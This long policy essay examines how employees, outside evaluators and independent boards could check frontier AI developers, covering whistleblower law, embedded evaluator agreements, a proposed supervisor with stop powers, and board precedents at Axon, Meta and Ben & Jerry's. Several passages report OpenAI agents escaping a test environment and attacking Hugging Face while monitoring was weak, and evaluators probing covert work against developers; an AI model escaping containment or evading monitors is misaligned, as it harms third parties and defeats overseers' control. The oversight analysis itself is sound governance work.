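SB 53 covers Ruth because assessing such risks is her job. If she has reasonable cause to think the danger is catastrophic, she can report it to her manager or the attorney general, and the company is not allowed to punish her for doing so. She can also use the anonymous channel, but if only three people have seen the test result, her manager may easily guess who sent the report.

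The release can still go ahead on Friday. The company does not owe Ruth an update until the following month, and its directors might not hear about her report for up to three months. The attorney general's staff could call the company on Wednesday, but SB 53 gives them no power to block the release. The law does require the company to follow its published safety framework. If the release breaks that framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue could simply pay.

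Ruth would lose SB 53's protection if she sent the results to a friend at METR or posted them online. The company could then fire her for breaching confidentiality, even if she was right about the virus. Refusing to approve the test report would also be risky. California's general whistleblower law protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

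Ruth has a good claim if the company fires her for writing to the attorney general. She might get her job back, and a judge can order temporary relief while the case continues. But any order would concern her employment, and people would already be using the model by then.

Korbak and Balesni would have a harder case than Ruth because much of their dispute with OpenAI concerns contact with METR and Greenblatt, who are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. They could argue that OpenAI was really punishing them for their internal warnings about monitoring. To win under SB 53, they would have to show that the warnings described a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act, and that the warnings contributed to their dismissals. No court has considered the question.

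### European law and the bill in Congress

European law protects a wider group of people, and sometimes lets them go public. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They may report internally or go straight to the authorities. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within about three months.

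A whistleblower may go public if earlier reports did not lead to suitable action in time, or if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. This provision comes closest to the fourth "Right to Warn" demand. But the whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to think that someone has broken the law, so an employee who considers a lawful release too dangerous may have no protection. How far the directive would help Ruth in San Francisco is also uncertain, since each EU country applies it through national law.

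The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses. An employee's report could prompt such a request, but the Commission would decide whether to make it and is unlikely to do so within four days.

The United States has no federal law written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities or AI violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025). Grassley and 22 whistleblower and AI groups that support the bill argue that restrictive severance and confidentiality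 agreements discourage people from coming forward, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports.

The bill was still in committee in July 2026. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to strengthen it by letting courts act before a case ends and by protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. These changes would make it safer for employees to speak up but would not let them delay a model.

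Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a leaked draft of a different federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated. The bill would override much of California's AI law. By his account, states could no longer require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. Employees might keep their protection for reporting a catastrophic danger, but they could lose the right to report breaches of the overridden rules.

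### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In posts quoted by thezvi, Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the frontier developers. The signatories included 394 people at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. It is harder to dismiss nearly 400 colleagues as alarmists than one worried researcher.

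Wang described the letter as a request for the US government to pace AI development, while the Wall Street Journal described it as a call for an international effort to slow development so that safety research could keep up. The signatories were therefore mainly seeking rules for the whole industry, which would avoid one company stopping while its rivals continue, and they gained no right to delay a particular model.

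Hindustan Times reports that company leaders Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing frontier research later in the summer, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity. They did so at least a month after the letter, and after METR had published its findings on Hugging Face. The letter helped give people a common word for what they wanted, but there is no public evidence that it delayed a release.

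Employees can put pressure on a company without any formal right. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. In 2023, for example, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. A letter asking governments to act, signed by perhaps a tenth of the industry, puts much less pressure on any one employer.

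### Rights that could hold a decision

California's and the EU's rules let employees report a danger, and "Pacing the Frontier" let them object together, but managers can release the model in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets staff interrupt a running experiment, but management created the rule and can withdraw it. Some workers in other industries have a legal right to stop work they consider dangerous. Employees at AI developers could have something closer to that right if their concerns triggered a short delay.

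One proposal would give employees who test models a right to a written answer. An employee would describe a specific hazard in writing, and the manager responsible for the release would have to reply before it went ahead. The reply would state whether the manager accepted the finding, what evidence there was against it, and why the release was still justified. A board committee would receive both documents. The employee could not block the release once the manager had replied.

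A power to delay, question or block decisions might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August, Constantin reports.

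If the executives had been required to send that answer in writing to the Safety and Security Committee, its members would have known that the monitoring was weak and could have asked for better monitoring before the tests continued. OpenAI has since said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But the employees' warning concerned internal tests, so a right that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

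Employees could force a board review by petition. For instance, ten people who had tested a model, or a fifth of the testing team if that was fewer, could ask the directors to review a specific danger. The release would wait for up to seven days while the directors heard from both sides and voted. A majority could let the release proceed but would have to record its reasons. Anthropic could notify the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust at the same time, so they would not have to rely on managers to tell them about the dispute.

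In Ruth's case, the right to a written answer would require her manager to respond before Friday. If he sent a careful reply on Thursday, the release could still go ahead on time. If enough of her colleagues signed a petition, it could delay the release until the following Friday. That is long enough to repeat a test, but probably too short to rebuild a weak safeguard.

A serious objection to petitions is that collecting signatures could spread details of a dangerous capability or an unreleased model to people who don't need to know them. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access but told staff not to share model architectures, because it considered the risk of a leak too high. A petition should therefore be open only to people who already have access to the evidence, and the board's lawyer could collect their names without showing them to management.

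Employees might also use these rights for purposes unrelated to safety, such as delaying a rival team's product or a military contract they dislike. They own shares too, and the staff letter of 2023 shows that they may organise on management's side. Requiring petitions to name a specific hazard would exclude some of these disputes, but someone would have to decide which petitions qualify. A director from outside the company would be a better choice than managers, who could reject the petitions they found most inconvenient.

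Even a seven-day delay could be harmful, especially if employees filed a new petition every week. A limit of one petition per release, unless new evidence appeared, would prevent weekly filings. The board should be able to waive the wait when delay is dangerous, such as when an update fixes a security flaw. For an ordinary release, a seven-day delay seems acceptable, given that Anthropic says it held back Mythos for four months.

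Written answers could become less honest. After California's lawsuit, OpenAI's managers know that a court may read their internal messages, so they might let lawyers write vague replies. Managers could also stop sceptics from petitioning by keeping them off the testing team. The board would need to see who had tested each model and hear from some of the testers in person.

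## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee can lose their job for telling the wrong outsider about a danger, but outside evaluators can tell the public what they find if their contract allows it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies with some of the access that staff have. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has already published a finding that casts doubt on Anthropic's view of its own models. Neither company has announced that an evaluator can delay a training run or a release.

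### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, citing bank supervision as a model. He wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI the same day. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The company added that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers could protect sensitive information.

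OpenAI had already been supporting independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception and offensive hacking, among other risks. Such tests show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how the company trains it, whether the company's monitors work and what worries the staff. An evaluator with an employee's access could look into all three.

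The promises of an employee's access and full freedom to publish are hard to keep together. Employees are allowed to see trade secrets because they have agreed not to publish them. An evaluator with both would have more power over those secrets than almost anyone on the staff.

### The dispute over publication

In the weeks after the pledges, and as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Proposals included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

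Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

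OpenAI had set stricter terms that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

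Redaction is most contentious when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, the way a company trains a model to reason may be commercially valuable and also determine whether monitors can follow that reasoning. A developer can redact such a detail genuinely to protect it from competitors and still remove the main evidence for an evaluator's warning.

Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

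More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

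Anthropic announced its scheme the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly | None announced |
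| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

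Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include the three kinds of information that are off limits. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of material removed without revealing it. Nobody has announced an independent referee for such disputes, so METR has no known way to reverse a redaction.

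Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is due to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

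The agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, apart from the exclusion of model architecture. The first tier does not, because its evaluators need approval to publish and are therefore under editorial control. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators must first learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. That might justify a trial period, but a trial also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable.

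### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI wants it to assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that tests designed to provoke it fail to do so, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

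METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring again.

According to ITPro, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. This looks a lot like contract work, according to thezvi. It is closer to help with safety research than to a check on management.

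Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public rules. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions, although OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

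Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs. If the logs were inconclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was unresolved, but they might not learn that a monitor had been off.

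The engineer might never have that conversation, because OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. An employee who wants to raise a concern without management's knowledge therefore cannot safely go to Apollo. Tomek Korbak's claim that OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR will make some staff even more cautious.

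### How the agreements compare with the pledges

| Term | September pledges | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Like that of the risk assessment teams | Set separately for each assessment |
| Duration | Permanent | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; a first phase for METR |
| Talking to staff | Not spelled out | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees only, for Apollo and Transluce |
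| Publication | Evaluators control their findings | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |
| Delaying a decision | Not promised | No such power announced | No such power announced |

OpenAI's scheme gives assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In many cases, OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

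OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

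Examining checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run reveals far more than testing a finished model, and nobody had forced the company to allow it. For those reasons, thezvi welcomed the scheme and the choice of assessors, though he criticized the scheme's limits. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start with a pilot, but not why Altman promised more than that, or why Anthropic could agree to broader terms with METR a month earlier.

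### What the evaluators have published

METR's most important report so far came out on 5 November and concerned the speed of research at Anthropic. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI accelerates its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts.

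After 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. It also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

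An outsider could hardly have reached these findings. Some of the evidence came from three unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. METR also used staff interviews and informal Slack polls, in which users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Self-ratings are weak evidence of productivity, but even those would be harder for OpenAI's assessors to collect, because they don't have access to Slack.

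Anthropic redacted most of the report's reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. It also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, although METR could still publish its conclusion that it saw no convincing evidence of major ones. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic did let an unwelcome conclusion appear, which is good evidence that it takes its promise not to veto findings seriously, but other researchers cannot check the most important part of the argument.

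Describing her colleagues' work, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. There is no public sign that the company has accepted this or delayed a training run or release because of the report. METR must have started the investigation by about 20 August, before Amodei's pledge, so the new scheme cannot be the only reason it succeeded.

Earlier reviews led to smaller changes. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report's public text accordingly. After the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, although METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. No outside evaluator has been publicly credited with changing a decision to train or release a model.

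### Who pays, chooses and can dismiss the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which means they can't hold its shares or take funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays any of its four assessors. Goodfire is in the most awkward position, because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but it is still unusual for an impartial evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

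Neither company has announced any protection for an evaluator who loses access after an unwelcome report. Instead of dismissing Apollo, OpenAI could decline to renew its four-month project. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would weaken this influence. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from shopping for a lenient one, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's own scheme meets the requirement on financial ties but has no such rating and assignment system. A rival developer might reasonably hesitate to let someone else choose who sees its secrets, but having a public body choose from a list of approved evaluators could address much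 of that concern.

### A supervisor who can stop things

The October 2026 preprint *Who Can Say No?* proposes going much further. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to have a supervisor, an independent team with employee access and authority to halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
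- letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment

OpenAI's agents got out by themselves in the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The last item would have covered that escape only if someone had chosen to let them out, so the supervisor would also need the power to stop an unsafe test.

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person who holds the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, and the independent body would administer it. No contributor could supply more than 20 percent of that body's own money, so it would need at least five contributors.

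Developers would first publish who holds which powers and who can override them, a step each could take without the others. A contract would then create the power to stop, and a law would eventually make it permanent. The contract would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign did not fall behind. It would have to specify what evidence a stop requires and how long a stop lasts, and provide a right to a quick appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, because a power that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing.

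With METR's evidence, such a supervisor at Anthropic in October could have halted the next large training run until the company showed that its planned protections against theft were in place. METR's best estimate of the acceleration was almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, but its range ran from well below to well above it. Halting would have been a false alarm if the true acceleration was 1.3 times, while waiting for better evidence would have meant missing a hazard if it was 3 times. METR could only publish, and Anthropic remained free to carry on training.

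The preprint leaves the standard of evidence to a later contract, although that standard would decide most disputes of this kind. Under its proposed terms, an independent body of five to seven people would judge whether companies have answered questions about control, and would not evaluate models. Yet the same body would be the last step in a dispute and the only one able to extend an emergency stop. Without its own technical staff, it would have to trust either the supervisor or the developer.

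Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. The paper presents its fifty historical examples as illustrations, not as proof that the design would work for AI.

### The comparison with bank supervision

Anthropic compares its scheme to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that bank supervision works because of features the scheme lacks. The supervisor's pay comes from the state or a levy, so a bank cannot withdraw it after a disagreement. The supervisor can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital.

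Anthropic's outside evaluators also work on a smaller scale than bank examiners. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee receives.

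Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023 even though its supervisor had most of what METR lacks. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, had broad powers, used many of them and had expressed concerns about the bank for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that FINMA never used its strongest power and said afterwards that its tools needed strengthening. They take this as a warning that supervisors must use the powers they hold. FINMA's request for stronger tools suggests a second explanation, that it lacked the right powers. Under either explanation, the supervisor's independence, access and legal authority were not enough to prevent the collapse.

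A supervisor at an AI developer might find it easier to act than a bank regulator does. Closing a bank can frighten depositors elsewhere and cause the panic the regulator wants to prevent, so the regulator has good reason to hesitate. Holding back an unreleased model takes nothing away from the developer's existing users. It mostly hurts the developer and people who would have benefited from the new model, and a short stop is easy to reverse.

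Knowing when to act would be harder. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but AI has no equivalent measure of danger. Computing power is easy to count but only roughly indicates what a model can do. FINMA also had years to notice warning signs, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company about two months after engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic.

A supervision contract also needs some way to make a company obey. The preprint's best precedent for a voluntary contract is the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with each other before the United States had a central bank. It examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the other members to settle its payments. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave a supervision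 contract and go on selling its models.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business with developers. Cloud providers have the most leverage, since no developer can train a large model without computing power. But Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud providers, are Anthropic's biggest backers and would lose money by cutting it off. A threat to stop doing business with a developer is more believable from insurers or government customers, who have less to gain from a fast release.

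### The White House Accord and state audit laws

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The one-page Accord makes independent evaluation one of four safety measures but does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and gives evaluators no power to stop anything. Still, OpenAI cited it as a reason for its November scheme. Citing the Accord also suits OpenAI better than citing Altman's pledge of employee-like access, because four limited assessments could satisfy the Accord but not the pledge.

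Binding rules on outside review were limited when Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared in June. The paper described regular use of independent evaluators as a step beyond what California and New York then required. Under its proposal, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's tests and Risk Reports. This would give the evaluator a right to scrutinize the developer's work, but the review would not delay a release.

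California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with audits. None of the three appears to let an auditor stop a training run or a release. The early SB 813 came closest to giving an outside body some leverage, because a certifier could have withdrawn its approval and left the developer more exposed in court. The developer could still have accepted that risk and released the model.

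## Independent boards and dissenting directors at other companies

Companies outside frontier AI have also given independent people a formal say in management's decisions. The weapons maker Axon had an ethics board that could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, and the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's could veto some uses of its brand. Axon paused the project its board opposed, even though that board had the least power of the three. The Ben & Jerry's directors had the most power, but their best-known use of it led to the opposite of what they wanted.

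### Axon's vote on Taser drones

Axon makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment. In May 2022 its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy, voted 8–4 against a pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. Police in the pilot would have used the drones only where doing so might keep them from having to fire a gun. The members knew Axon could ignore the vote, so they also worked on the controls a responsible pilot would need and began a public report.

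On 2 June, about a week after a mass shooting at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan, which the board had never evaluated, to station armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Nine members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had warned Axon against constant surveillance for years and, before the announcement, had pleaded with it to pull back. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* gives the board's size as 12, which is consistent with the vote.

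PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the idea, saying it might save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety. After the resignations, Axon said it had paused development, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The public departure of nine experts apparently changed the company's plans after the vote had failed to do so.

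Axon's board members could use the threat of resignation only once. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, write that the resignations effectively ended the board after three years. Axon replaced it with a council that comments on a limited number of products. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, which summarises the former members' reasons for their vote, says that Axon was still pursuing armed drones when they published those reasons. The resignations won a pause, but the members who resigned could no longer follow Axon's plans from inside the company.

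Before 2022, its members say, the board helped keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuaded the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The members had stayed when Axon rejected their advice on other occasions, but they found it intolerable that the company promised to consult them and then did not. A developer that wants useful advisers could at least bar itself from announcing a product until they have reviewed its intended use.

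### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises over content on its platforms. The board takes individual cases, mostly appeals from users, and decides whether a post on Facebook or Instagram stays up. Meta has to follow these rulings. The board also recommends changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta can reject those recommendations.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own tally, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable share, but "in part" may include many cases in which Meta adopted only the easier parts of a proposal.

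The board's rules allow up to 90 days for an ordinary case. Since 2023, the board has also had a faster procedure for urgent cases, which takes between 48 hours and 30 days. Frontier AI developers could probably accept the faster schedule for a disputed release, but 90 days would be a long wait for a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks.

Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a similar board. Restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing. Changing a policy can be expensive, and the board can only recommend policy changes. A single AI model release may be worth billions of dollars, so managers would find a binding ruling on one much harder to accept. An AI developer's board would also need technical staff and access to the developer's tests to judge a model, whereas any board member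 can read a disputed post.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their minimum conditions include funding that the company cannot take back, fixed terms, and removal of members only for cause. The company would have to respond publicly to both rulings and recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos work for a body of this kind and so have an interest in promoting the model, though they admit that it is "far from perfect". Their conditions on money and removal are sensible for any body that may have to oppose the company that created it. Neither Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, nor OpenAI's safety committee, which does not publish its decisions, would meet all of the pair's conditions.

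### What Ben & Jerry's directors could do

Ben & Jerry's gave its independent directors stronger rights than Axon or Meta gave their boards, and put those rights in a contract. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker in 2000 and agreed to preserve its progressive "social mission". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

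The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable donations. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive, so every employee answered to someone it had appointed.

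Ben & Jerry's independent board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. According to the board, the chief executive proposed in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which would have devastated the local economy. The directors objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but they did not sue until 2022.

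The open conflict began over sales in the West Bank. Israeli law did not let the local licensee, Avi Zinger, refuse to sell in Israeli settlements while selling in Israel. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to this promise and told NBC so.

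Unilever then bypassed the directors, who had tried to end Zinger's temporary licence. In June 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

### The lawsuits and the new board

The directors and their chair, Anuradha Mittal, have been fighting Unilever or its successor in court for most of the time since:

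| Started | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The board sues Unilever over the transfer to Zinger | Settled in December 2022; Unilever promises $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and purchases of Palestinian almonds |
| 2023 | Unilever rejects the first groups Mittal selects | An arbitrator finds the refusal reasonable in March 2024 |
| November 2024 | The board sues over blocked donations, almond payments and social media posts, and later over its own removal | A judge dismisses most of the claims in August 2026 |
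| 2026 | Mittal sues Unilever and its successor for defamation | Undecided |
| September 2026 | The successor accuses Mittal of breaching her duties | Undecided |

Because the parties settled the first case, it produced no final ruling on whether Unilever could lawfully bypass the board's veto.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Ben & Jerry's then introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025) reported that the company told three directors they were no longer eligible. Ben & Jerry's also asked the directors to reaffirm that they would follow the new owner's code of conduct, which it described as consistent with the 2000 merger agreement. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January six of the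 board's eight members had gone, and the two who remained had links to the parent companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the ten claims brought by Ben & Jerry's independent board, and part of an eighth. Stempel reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the judge held the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and sue in their own names over money they say Unilever failed to pay.

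Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte, and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, to weaken the social mission. A spokesperson responded that the appointments would provide the governance the merger agreement calls for (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

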